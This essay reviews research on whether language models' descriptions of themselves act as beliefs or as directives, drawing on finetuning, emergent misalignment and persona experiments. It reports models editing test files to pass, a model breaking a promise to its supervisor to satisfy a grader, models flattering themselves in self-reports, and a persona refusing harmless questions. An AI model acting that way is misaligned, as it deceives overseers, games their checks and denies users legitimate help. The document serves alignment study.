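Most of these documents were transcripts with a commentary. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues wrote abstracts, explainers and similar texts without transcripts about the same conduct, such as an AI playing down the symptoms of a heart attack. The transcripts reduced bad behavior more, though the descriptions still brought it well below the level without documents. The comparison is slightly uneven because both models were trained on 300 million tokens of these documents, but there were only 140 million tokens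 of distinct descriptions and 262 million of distinct transcripts, so the model trained on descriptions went through its texts about twice.

Some of the benefit may also be unrelated to the conduct the documents describe. In three control sets, the AI did nothing harmful in the special mode; in one, it related every question to baking. These sets still reduced bad advice by 9 percentage points on average and other bad behavior by 13, compared with 31.5 and 20 for the main sets. A model may learn from any such document that behavior in the special mode doesn't carry over outside it.

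A model learns the transcripts in a document as part of a text about some AI, whereas it learns demonstrations as its own replies. But the transcripts look much like the examples that come later, so they could help by making those examples easier to recognize, which would fit with the description serving as a hypothesis, or by giving the model practice in the conduct, which would fit with the description serving as an aim.

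Models seem to learn the description itself better from ordinary documents than from dialogue. Kutasov and colleagues turned documents about Claude's constitution into questions with answers from the assistant, and models trained on these recalled the constitution less well. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that unfamiliar claims in the assistant's voice may instead teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

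### A hypothesis about the examples, or a standing aim

If a description works as a hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives its effect. For any account h of what the examples have in common,

P(h | documents, examples) ∝ P(h | documents) × P(examples | h).

In the cheese experiment, both accounts predict the demonstrations equally well, so the last factor is the same for both and any difference comes from the documents. Examples that favor one account should quickly outweigh the documents. Suppose a dispatcher who follows the charter breaks it 5% of the time, while one who seeks profit takes the cheaper crew 95% of the time. Each example of the dispatcher taking a cheaper crew over the charter's choice multiplies the odds in favor of profit by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and ten such examples multiply them by about six trillion.

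Baines and colleagues used 164 such examples, and the model that had read about the charter abandoned it in most cases. When they reversed the experiment, a model that had read about profit chose the profitable crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. The models shifted in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, though far less decisively than an ideal reasoner would. But training on contrary examples would also weaken an aim, so the result is consistent with both readings.

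The readings make clearer predictions about a model that gets only the description. On the hypothesis reading, the model should learn what the described character does, but its conduct should change little unless it also has reason to think that it is writing that character's replies. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculated what a description is worth to an ideal reasoner who isn't sure that it applies. In their model, the task is to learn d hidden numbers, each of which varies around zero with variance τ₀². A description offers a guess at each number. With probability p it is about the right task, and the numbers then vary around the guesses with the smaller variance τ². Otherwise the guesses are useless. Without examples, the expected squared error is

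[(1 − p²) τ₀² + p² τ²] d.

With d = 5, τ₀² = 10 and τ² = 0.01, the error is 50 with no description and 0.05 with one that certainly applies. The error is 9.5 at p = 0.9 and 49.5 at p = 0.1, so even a very precise description barely reduces the error when p is low.

Examples help the reasoner find out whether the description applies. Nguyen and colleagues measure the value of a description as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. At p = 0.9, the description is worth 4.7 examples before the reasoner has seen any, and 83.5 after it has seen 100. The calculation is about descriptions in a prompt, and real language models underused precise descriptions unless they could reason before answering. Still, the result fits the hypothesis reading, which requires a belief to have little effect alone and a large effect after a few matching examples.

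On the aim reading, a model with only the description already wants to act as described, and the examples teach it how. The description alone should be enough when the conduct is easy, and any examples that teach the same skill should help, whether or not they fit the character. The results for Acaciawl go against both predictions. Naming a favorite tree takes no practice, yet the model didn't favor acacias after reading the documents alone. Answers about cats and answers about owls teach a model to state a favorite equally well, but only the answers about owls led the model to favor acacias. The system prompts gave no practice, only a sign of which character the model was playing.

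This is good evidence that a description can work as a hypothesis, but weaker evidence that an assistant's description of itself works that way. Acaciawl is an invented third party, and Hahm and colleagues had the documents state that general AI assistants have no favorite trees, so the model had no reason to form an aim of its own from the documents.

Two other results complicate the hypothesis reading. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws in their tests. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. If it had used the view to interpret its own conduct, learning to hack should not have made it worse in other ways. But after reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale of general misconduct, while hacking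 models that hadn't been trained on the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Presenting hacking as acceptable in the prompt during training did prevent the harm.

The same method worked for a new association. After training on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. In Bayesian terms, the older association had a much higher prior. This explains why the documents contradicting it failed to help, but not why the model seemed to sincerely hold one view of hacking while generalizing from another. At least in this one model, what produced the answers about hacking did not shape later conduct.

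The second complication comes from an invented programming language. Baines and colleagues described its rules in documents and then demonstrated only four of the eight they tested. As the models trained on the examples, they followed the other four rules less often. If the models had aimed to follow the whole language, practicing half of the rules should not have weakened that aim. A hypothesis could lose support if the demonstrated programs had room for the missing rules and didn't use them. That would be evidence that this programmer ignores those rules, whereas questions about owls are no evidence about trees. The models may also have simply forgotten what they weren't practicing.

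The description-only results are therefore less conclusive than they seem. A model whose conduct doesn't change may have a belief it doesn't apply to itself, or an aim it can't yet carry out. A large effect is also ambiguous when the model may only be making a prediction, as in the multiple-choice tests of Tice and colleagues. Few tests on chat models use descriptions alone, because a pretrained model needs some training on conversations before it can serve as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues tested models for blackmail after training them on documents and stories, but those models had also trained on a small set of ordinary assistant conversations. These conversations may have been enough for the models to learn whose replies they were writing.

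The examples change the model's conduct, which a hypothesis can't do by itself. The description only needs to influence which other conduct changes along with the conduct in the examples. So two copies of a model could behave very differently after the same examples, as the dispatchers did, even if the documents had only taught them what such dispatchers do.

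## Testing whether the description follows conduct

If Anscombe's detective sees the man put margarine in his basket, the detective writes down "margarine", even if he expected butter. A model's description of itself is like the detective's record if it changes when the model's conduct changes. Researchers can test this by training a model to behave differently, without telling it how it now behaves, and then asking it to describe itself.

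In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether a model's description of its conduct follows the conduct itself. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), Betley's team finetuned models on examples that showed a habit without describing it, such as writing insecure code or making high-risk decisions. The models could later describe these habits without seeing examples in the conversation. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues had trained models on a narrower task, predicting features of their own answers, such as the second word. They took the models' success as evidence of privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

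Vaugrante and colleagues went a step further and asked whether a model's account of itself would change back when its conduct did.

### Making a model harmful, then restoring it

They finetuned one copy each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another copy of each on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Both kinds of training can cause emergent misalignment, and these models began to give dangerous advice and repeat harmful stereotypes. The researchers then retrained each harmful model on correct answers or secure code, and none of the examples described the model.

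To measure conduct, the researchers had other language models write 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, discrimination or harmful advice. The model under test answered each prompt ten times, a separate copy of GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. To measure the model's view of itself, they asked it to describe itself using six pairs of traits, including good or evil, harmless or harmful, and honest or dishonest. It answered by choosing a word, giving a number or rating a statement. In a less direct version, it read that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and then answered an unrelated question.

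On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 in the original models to 0.53 in the harmful ones, and fell to 0.19 in the restored ones. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.55, then fell to 0.34. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order. The fall in self-rating is close to a report effect, except that it compares the same models before and after further training instead of parallel copies.

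The results for individual models are less tidy. Each cell gives the score for the original, harmful and restored versions.

| Training | Size | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Full | 0.07, 0.80, 0.18 | 0.01, 0.69, 0.06 |
| Trivia | Mini | 0.08, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.02, 0.67, 0.26 |
| Trivia | Nano | 0.07, 0.73, 0.60 | 0.09, 0.65, 0.14 |
| Code | Full | 0.07, 0.41, 0.17 | 0.01, 0.51, 0.14 |
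| Code | Mini | 0.08, 0.56, 0.32 | 0.02, 0.28, 0.29 |
| Code | Nano | 0.07, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.09, 0.35, 0.23 |

The self-ratings of both full-size models rose and fell with their conduct. All four smaller models also rated themselves as worse after the harmful training, but none described the second change well. The small trivia models went back to rating themselves as mostly harmless while remaining nearly as harmful as before. The mini code model became much less harmful, but its self-rating didn't change. The nano code model's self-rating improved, although its conduct didn't. Including the original models, which score close to zero on both measures, raises the correlation from about 0.64 to about 0.80, calculated from the averages in the table.

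The trivia models may have learned only to answer questions wrongly, rather than a fact about themselves. They were trained on 800 wrong answers, and for a model that has so far been harmless, the wrong answer to "Are you harmless or harmful?" is "harmful". Training on correct answers would then bring back "harmless", whether or not the model still wrote insults when asked. This would explain why the small trivia models' self-ratings recovered but their conduct did not. It doesn't explain the full-size code model, which had learned to write bad code rather than to answer questions falsely, yet rated itself at 0.51 and later at 0.14. That model is the study's best evidence that a self-description can work as a record of conduct.

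Some of the mismatch could also come from counting only the worst of ten answers. Suppose the second round of training cut a model's share of harmful answers from 50% to 20%. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten would fall only from 99.9% to 89%, so the harmfulness score would barely change. An accurate self-rating, however, should fall a lot. Vaugrante and colleagues wanted to capture each model's full potential for harm, and the worst answer is a reasonable measure of that. But most people would take "Are you harmful?" to be about how the model usually behaves, which the worst answer measures poorly.

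The models also chose between two actions in hypothetical situations, such as telling the truth or misleading someone when the truth conflicted with their objectives. The restored nano trivia model picked the bad option only 8% of the time, down from 79%, although its harmfulness score was still 0.60. Anyone testing it only with these questions would have thought that the second training had worked. This is another reason to treat a choice between described options as closer to a report than to conduct.

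Vaugrante and colleagues concede that a harmful model might describe itself as harmful simply because finetuning taught it to, without examining itself. If so, its report and its conduct have a common cause, as the barometer reading and the storm do in Stampe's example. Report and conduct can also diverge widely. In the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, the largest model kept saying it preferred rules to profit after it had mostly stopped following the charter.

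### Predicting conduct in particular situations

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict in which situations they are more likely to misbehave. They used nine evaluations, including ones for demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which gave twelve entries. For each model and evaluation, they correlated the rates the model predicted for itself with the rates they had measured.

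When the model saw only a description of each situation, its predictions were almost useless, with an average correlation of +0.04 with its measured conduct. The correlation rose to +0.19 when the model also saw its own measured rates in other situations, and to +0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. When the researchers showed it those same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", its answers correlated with its own conduct at +0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated with its conduct at +0.35 on average, and those models' measured behavior reached +0.53.

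The answers seem to describe AI assistants in general, including the one giving them. A model's predictions from the exact questions fitted its own behavior at +0.27 and other models' behavior at +0.25. When each model read every model's past results and predicted the rest, it also did no better with its own results than with another model's.

One might reply that there was nothing individual to know, if all assistants give way to the user on the same subjects. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior was specific to that model:

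specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that sampling noise allows. For ability on exam subjects, the share was only about 4%, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. It was as high as 97% on tests of whether an agent breaks a policy. The failure of self-reports on those tests is more informative, because each model had its own pattern to report and the self-reports correlated with it at only +0.01 and +0.08. However, these tests involve long interactions, which are hard for anyone to forecast from a description.

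On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them fairly, frontier models' self-reports were only 0.02 more accurate than those of smaller models, a difference well within the margin of error. Models gave much the same answers when the researchers asked again, so the answers weren't random, but they contained little information about the particular model giving them.

The one consistent effect of asking models about "you" was to make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. When they were shown the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

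Part of this bias may come from how models understand the question. When Blandfort and Pawar asked what "you" would do, the models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of exactly zero. When the researchers asked the same question about AI agents in general, the share of zeros fell from 72% to 49%, and the models tended to estimate a frequency instead. Anscombe drew a similar contrast between an expression of intention, "I am going to buy butter", and a prediction, a doctor's "he is going to be sick". If "I would not" expresses an intention, then a model that goes on to do the thing has made a mistake in its action rather than in a prediction.

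But an effective intention should also affect what the model does. If a model estimates that it misbehaves far less often in some situation than AI agents in general, and this expresses an intention it acts on, it should behave better there than other models do. Blandfort and Pawar looked for this relation in four versions of the experiment and found correlations between −0.03 and +0.05. The models' statements about themselves didn't track how their conduct differed from other models', and didn't seem to produce those differences either.

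### How both results can hold

Vaugrante's team compared different versions of a model, whose overall conduct had changed a great deal, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within one version. A self-report can be informative about the overall level of a behavior without showing how it differs between situations. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 4%, 8% and 12% of three kinds of request before finetuning, and to 64%, 68% and 72% afterwards. If its self-reports were "about 8%" for every kind before finetuning and "about 68%" for every kind afterwards, they would capture the overall change exactly. Both versions would still score zero on Blandfort and Pawar's measure, because the self-reports don't show which requests are riskier.

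People can have the same kind of partial self-knowledge. A man who has started drinking heavily may know that he drinks far more than he did last year, but not whether he drinks more on Tuesdays or Thursdays.

The generic account that Blandfort and Pawar found also doesn't explain why models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful finetuning. A model that described itself only by how assistants usually behave would have kept calling itself harmless. Finetuning changed how the model describes either itself or AI in general. Vaugrante and colleagues can't tell which, because they didn't ask the harmful models how harmful other AI agents are. If the models' ratings of other agents rose as much as their self-ratings, they might only have acquired a more negative view of AI, or a habit of giving dark answers.

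Whether a model's description follows its conduct may also depend on where the conduct comes from. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared self-reports with behavior on four tasks in 11 frontier models. When the report and the behavior came from separate conversations, they agreed only for conduct that didn't depend much on the immediate prompt, such as implicit bias acquired in training. For sycophancy, which the user's remarks provoke, the agreement collapsed. Harmfulness from finetuning is also trained in, so on this account a model should be able to report it. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this account less well, since their models described their own demographic bias no better than their sycophancy.

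Within a single conversation, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that self-reports matched behavior much more closely, as closely as in people, when the questions were about the model's intention to do one specific thing. This can't count as evidence that the self-reports are a record of conduct, because the stated intention is still in the context when the model acts, and the model may act to match it. Giving the model a persona in the prompt made its self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't bring its behavior into line with them.

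### Training a model to predict itself

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using a large collection of yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behavior. They measured how much more readily each model endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varies a lot between models, so a model can't predict its own gap from general knowledge of assistants. They then finetuned each model on example questions followed by the number of times in 100 that it had answered "yes" to questions of that kind.

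All four models became better at predicting their own gap on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on. For Google's Gemma, the correlation rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. But the fixed-point problem appeared here, because the training also changed the gap itself, by only 0.05 for Gemma and by 0.27 for Meta's Llama. The detective doesn't have this problem, because what he writes in his notebook doesn't change what the shopper buys.

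Models that had learned to predict these rates also showed no consistent improvement on the other evaluations. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training, Llama's accuracy in predicting features of its next answer rose from 46% to 74%, but its reports of how it behaves across situations stayed as poor as before. They hypothesize that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its coming answer, so finetuning only has to connect that information to a report. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't in the activations at any one moment, so the model can only learn it as a separate fact.

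In one case a model's self-reports improved without any gain in self-knowledge. After the Binder-style training, Llama described its own demographic bias more accurately, but a prediction based only on other models' behavior improved by about the same amount. Llama's conduct had become more typical, which made it easier for anyone to predict. A model can therefore come to match its description because its conduct changed, even if nobody intended the change.

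### Correcting a description that changes conduct

The developer could measure the model again after training, correct the description and repeat. An invented example shows where this leads. As before, let f(r) be the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests after training on the statement that it refuses at rate r, and suppose that

f(r) = 0.2 + 0.5r.

The developer begins with the statement that the model refuses 20% of the time. After training, it refuses at a rate of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the statement is now false. The developer goes back to the original model and trains it on the corrected figure of 0.3, and it refuses at 0.35. Correcting again gives 0.375, and the figures settle at 0.4, where the description and the conduct agree:

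0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The starting point makes no difference, because only one description is true and corrections based on the evidence move the description toward it. If the developer first describes a rate of 0.9, the corrections go through 0.65 and 0.525 and also end at 0.4.

The final description is accurate, and it became accurate through correction, as a record should. Yet it also accounts for half of the refusals, since the model would refuse only 20% of the time if the description put the rate at zero. So a model's report can match its conduct perfectly, even as a result of patient measurement, while the state behind the report works partly as a directive. The developer also made the corrections, whereas Smith's test is whether the state itself tends to disappear when the model has evidence against it.

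The feedback amplifies other changes in conduct. Suppose some unrelated training lowers the model's refusal rate by 10 points, so that f(r) = 0.1 + 0.5r. The rate first drops from 0.4 to 0.3. When the developer corrects the description to 0.3, the rate falls further, and repeated corrections bring it down to 0.2, so keeping the description accurate doubles the drop. In general, if each point in the description adds b points to conduct, with b between 0 and 1, correcting the description multiplies a lasting change by 1/(1 − b).

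A description could also push conduct in the opposite direction, as when a model treats documents about bad AIs as a warning. If f(r) = 1 − r, a description of 0.2 produces a rate of 0.8, and correcting the description to 0.8 produces a rate of 0.2. Repeated corrections alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, although a description of 0.5 would be true.

The difficult case for direction of fit is f(r) = r, where the model's conduct matches whatever description it has learned. Measuring the conduct will then confirm whichever description the developer chose, so the evidence can't favor one description over another.

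### Beliefs that make themselves true

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses several cases that Hilary Greaves devised. In one, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. He knows that his chance of success equals his credence, or degree of belief, that he will succeed. He is in the same position as the model with f(r) = r.

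Suppose all that Bob wants is an accurate belief. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if he succeeds and 0 if he fails. If his credence is y, he succeeds with chance y, and the expected inaccuracy is

y(1 − y)² + (1 − y)y² = y(1 − y).

The jumper's expected squared error is 0.25 when he is 50% confident and zero when he is certain either way. He can therefore minimize it equally well by becoming certain that he will reach the other side or certain that he will fall. Similarly, a model that learned to minimize errors about itself might become perfectly predictable by always refusing or by never refusing.

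Konek and Levinstein think that this reasoning evaluates the act of adopting a belief, when the question is how good the belief itself is. An act is good or bad according to its effects. A belief is good, as a belief, to the extent that it fits the world, and it is no better for having changed the world to fit. They compare this to choosing a birthday present for your partner. You could find out what she wants and buy it, or you could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may produce a better match, but it isn't a way of finding a present that suits her.

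On their view, Bob should take his current situation as given and ask whether some other credence would fit it better. If he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%, and no other credence would be more accurate. The same is true at 90%. So any credence is rational for him by the standard of mind-to-world fit. His wish to survive is an excellent reason to prefer 100%, but a practical one. A developer who describes a model as always refusing, knowing that the description will make itself true, has the same kind of reason. The resulting description is accurate, but the developer didn't choose it by looking at what the model does.

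Another of Greaves's cases shows a drawback of this view. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the others will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. If Emily believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and she does best by being 50% confident about each. Her squared errors then add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could become certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out, and she could predict this with certainty. Her only error would be about the first child, for a total of 1.

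Greaves argues that a theory on which only accuracy matters must recommend that Emily deceive herself. Konek and Levinstein reply that she would be irrational to do so, even though she would be right about more things. Given what she can see, she would have to admit that a different set of beliefs fits the world better than her own.

A similar case could arise for a model. Suppose it has read fifty transcripts in which the assistant helped with harmful requests. If it could make itself believe that these lapses never happened, it might refuse every future harmful request, and its description of itself as an assistant that declines would be true from then on. The false belief would therefore lead to many true beliefs about its future conduct. Mind-to-world fit still requires the model to keep the accurate belief about the transcripts, and to revise its general description as far as they support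 a revision.

Konek and Levinstein's account is a standard for good beliefs, not a definition of belief, so a model might have beliefs that fail to meet it. An experimenter can still use the standard, under which a good belief would respond to the model's current conduct and not to the conduct that a new description would bring about.

When f(r) = r, the experimenter can observe that response only by breaking the match between description and conduct. Suppose the model describes itself as refusing 60% of harmful requests, and it does refuse 60%. The experimenter then intervenes on its activations so that one in three refusals fails, lowering the rate to 40%, and shows the model the count. If the description is a directive, it should stay at 60%, and the model should try to make up for the lost refusals. If it is a record, it should fall to 40%. But conduct still follows the description, so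 the model would then try to refuse only 40% of requests and, with a third of those refusals failing, would succeed in about 27%. Each new count would lower the description again, and the rate would keep falling toward zero.

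## Checking for a separate desire to act as described

A model's conduct can match a description that is only a record, because a separate desire may explain the conduct. Suppose a man finds a detective's list of the groceries another man bought, and buys the same things because he wants them. If he reads the list after a large lunch, he may buy nothing, although he learns just as much about what the other man bought.

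An experimenter can look for the same pattern in a model by keeping the description fixed and changing what the model is trying to do. A directive should keep pushing conduct in the same direction, even if a stronger motive sometimes outweighs it. The effect of a belief that relies on a separate desire should grow, shrink or even reverse as that desire changes.

### Beliefs about what a grader rewards

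The best example so far is the programming study mentioned earlier, though the beliefs in it are about graders rather than the model itself. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader scores highly, and its conduct will look the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on such beliefs.

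They chose matters of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and a rival authority, such as the model's users, prefers loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. For a style f and its alternative ¬f, they measured

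grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

Here R is how often the model's programs use f. In the first term, the model has learned that the grader G prefers f and the rival D prefers ¬f. In the second term, it has learned the reverse. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the rival's.

The experiment includes a rival authority because an earlier version without one failed. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents in which European law favors comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities shifted by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described. A directive to write comprehensions would have had the same effect, so the shift in conduct didn't show what the model's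 goal was. When two authorities conflict, each copy reads about as much in favor of one style as the other, so a model that adopted any style it read praise for would show no gap.

The documents also don't describe how models behave, because a model might have copied any behavior they described. They are therefore not self-descriptions, and the resulting belief, that a grader prefers comprehensions, is clearly not a directive.

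### The same belief in models with different aims

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed its tests. The copy learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave this copy and the unmodified model the same documents about graders. On short programming tasks, the grader gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the trained copy, averaged over three rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15 after similar training. Redwood had already judged that Kimi absorbed the training less thoroughly.

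The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. If both versions of gpt-oss-120b came to believe the same thing about the grader, the extra 53 points came from a difference in what they were disposed to pursue. The 86-point gap also slightly exceeds the smallest possible conduct effect in the dispatcher experiment, 82 points. An ordinary belief can therefore change conduct as much as any self-description has so far, so a large conduct effect is not a sign of world-to-mind fit.

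The gap also grew during ordinary reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gaps involving the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but the results on the other two were mixed.

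They then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after documents with those preferences reversed. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

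Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f).

On this scale, the promise-breaking gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The early version moved much less, even though it had more room to move in both directions.

One record of the late version's reasoning, which the researchers picked as a vivid case, shows the model acting on both the belief and the desire. The model recalled from the documents that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task was impossible, worked out that the tests would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. In Smith's terms, φ is breaking the promise and ψ is getting a pass from the grader. The model had also learned from the same kind of document what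 the leadership wanted, but this belief didn't stop it.

Højmark and colleagues found that neither better learning of the documents nor longer reasoning, which would give the late version more chances to remember them, adequately explained the rise. A general improvement in using the documents should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and European law. The researchers can't rule out that finetuning changed more than the intended beliefs, and the o3 results come from a single training run.

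They also varied the motive directly, by training copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, each copy sided with the authority it was trained to please. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's tendency to side with the grader. The copy did side with users more than the original model had.

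### A model that learns about Qwen's mistakes

To apply this method to a description of an assistant, an experimenter needs a way to change whether the model is trying to act as that assistant. In a 2026 experiment, researchers did this by changing the system prompt of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They wanted to know whether such a model predicts what the character called Qwen would say, or whether post-training has turned it into that character, with no predictor behind it.

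The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 synthetic documents in which Qwen believes something false and which make clear that Qwen is wrong. In one case, Qwen believes that pyruvate dehydrogenase, a group of enzymes that helps cells get energy from sugar, can work without lipoic acid. A model that predicts Qwen's answers should repeat the mistake, while a model that only tries to answer correctly should avoid it.

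The researchers tested the model with no system prompt, with a prompt saying it was Claude, and with three prompts that assigned it the identity of Qwen: a short statement of identity, a request to role-play, and a long prompt like those used in commercial products. They asked eight questions about Qwen, such as "Which AI model gets this enzyme wrong?", and eight about the enzyme itself. The model answered each question four times, and another language model scored how strongly its answers expressed the belief in question.

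The model accepted the claim about Qwen under all five prompts. It gave the false answer about the enzyme more often under the prompts that made it Qwen, and most often when asked to role-play. In answers chosen to show the contrast, it answered correctly as Claude, but as Qwen it denied that lipoic acid was needed and made up a chemical mechanism to explain why. In both roles it named Qwen as the model that gets this wrong.

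The Claude prompt controls for an unwanted effect of training. If the documents had led the model to believe that the enzyme works without lipoic acid, it should have made the mistake under the Claude prompt too. The model repeated the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen prompts, so training may have had a similar effect there. But that claim is a popular myth, which the model must have encountered long before this training.

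The model repeated a mistake less often when doing so could hurt the user. Nickel carbonyl is a highly toxic compound that can form at room temperature. In one set of documents, Qwen believes that it forms only under industrial conditions. The model was less willing to say this as Qwen than to repeat the mistake about lipoic acid. It was also less willing to repeat false claims about ether, hydrofluoric acid and eating laundry detergent pods, although the request to role-play had more effect on the claim about detergent pods. But the model also rarely repeated an apparently harmless mistake about hemoglobin.

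The researchers also tried putting the documents in the conversation instead of training on them. They could fit at most 30,000 tokens, which they placed in the user's first message with a trivial question about the documents. The model again accepted that Qwen held the false belief, but it did not repeat the belief under any of the prompts.

Some of the documents described habits instead of beliefs. After training on documents in which Qwen refuses harmless questions about China, the model refused such questions more often as Qwen than as Claude. For example, when asked to suggest gifts for a funeral in Beijing, it declined as Qwen but suggested several as Claude. It also picked up a habit of using the name "Thorne", mainly as Qwen. When the China documents were in the conversation, the system prompt made little difference, and the score was higher with the Claude prompt than with the Qwen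 prompt.

In a related test, the researchers trained the model on facts that Qwen shouldn't know, about events after its original training data ended, then asked about them. The model declined to answer 17% of the time when role-playing as Qwen, 5% under the short Qwen prompt, 2% as Claude, and never without a prompt. Before this training it had declined between 36% and 56% of the time, so whether it knew the answer affected how often it declined far more than which character it was playing.

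Only one part of the experiment used opposite descriptions. In one set of documents Qwen games its rewards more than other models do, and in another it does so less. The researchers then measured how far the model adjusted its answers to the user's politics. Writing r for this rate, we can calculate how much the conduct effect depends on the persona:

[r(more, Qwen) − r(less, Qwen)] − [r(more, Claude) − r(less, Claude)].

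The first bracket is the conduct effect when the model is Qwen, and the second is the effect when it is Claude. Under the short Qwen prompt, the rate rose after one set of documents and fell after the other, so the first bracket was positive. Under the Claude prompt, the rate was about the same after both sets, so the second bracket was close to zero. We would expect this if the description affects conduct only when combined with a motive that the Qwen prompt supplies. But the long Qwen prompt gave results much like those with no prompt, so the evidence is weaker than the short prompts suggest.

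The researchers considered their results largely negative, because they had thought it plausible that the model would take on Qwen's mistakes much more strongly. Instead, it often firmly accepted the claim about Qwen but acted on it only some of the time. They concluded that Qwen3-32B is mostly well described as being the Qwen character, with some signs of a predictor. Reasoning before answering also slowed the adoption of the mistakes. With it, the Qwen prompts took more than 3,000 training steps to produce the level of false answers they reached by step 500 without it.

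### The argument from switching personas

A weak effect on conduct gives little support to a theory on which the model predicts Qwen, but it helps in judging direction of fit. The model has the same parameters under every system prompt, so whatever it learned from the documents is present in every conversation. It describes Qwen as making the mistake under both the Claude prompt and the Qwen prompts. It usually doesn't make the mistake itself under the Claude prompt, but does so more often under the Qwen prompts. Holding the description is therefore not enough to change the model's conduct, and the system prompt must add something. A Humean, who thinks that no belief motivates action without a desire, would say that it adds a desire to act as Qwen.

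The model can also use the description for purposes other than acting as described. In one answer given as Claude, it correctly explained that nickel carbonyl forms at room temperature, then used what it had learned about Qwen to warn the user that some Qwen models get this wrong.

A defender of the directive could reply that directives often have conditions. The notice "Staff wash their hands before returning to work" applies to a waiter during his shift, but not when he eats at the restaurant on his day off. Perhaps training left the model with a directive to make the mistake when it is Qwen, and the Claude prompt merely fails to meet that condition. The warning to the user doesn't refute this, because people can learn from a directive that doesn't apply to them, as customers can learn about the kitchen from the notice.

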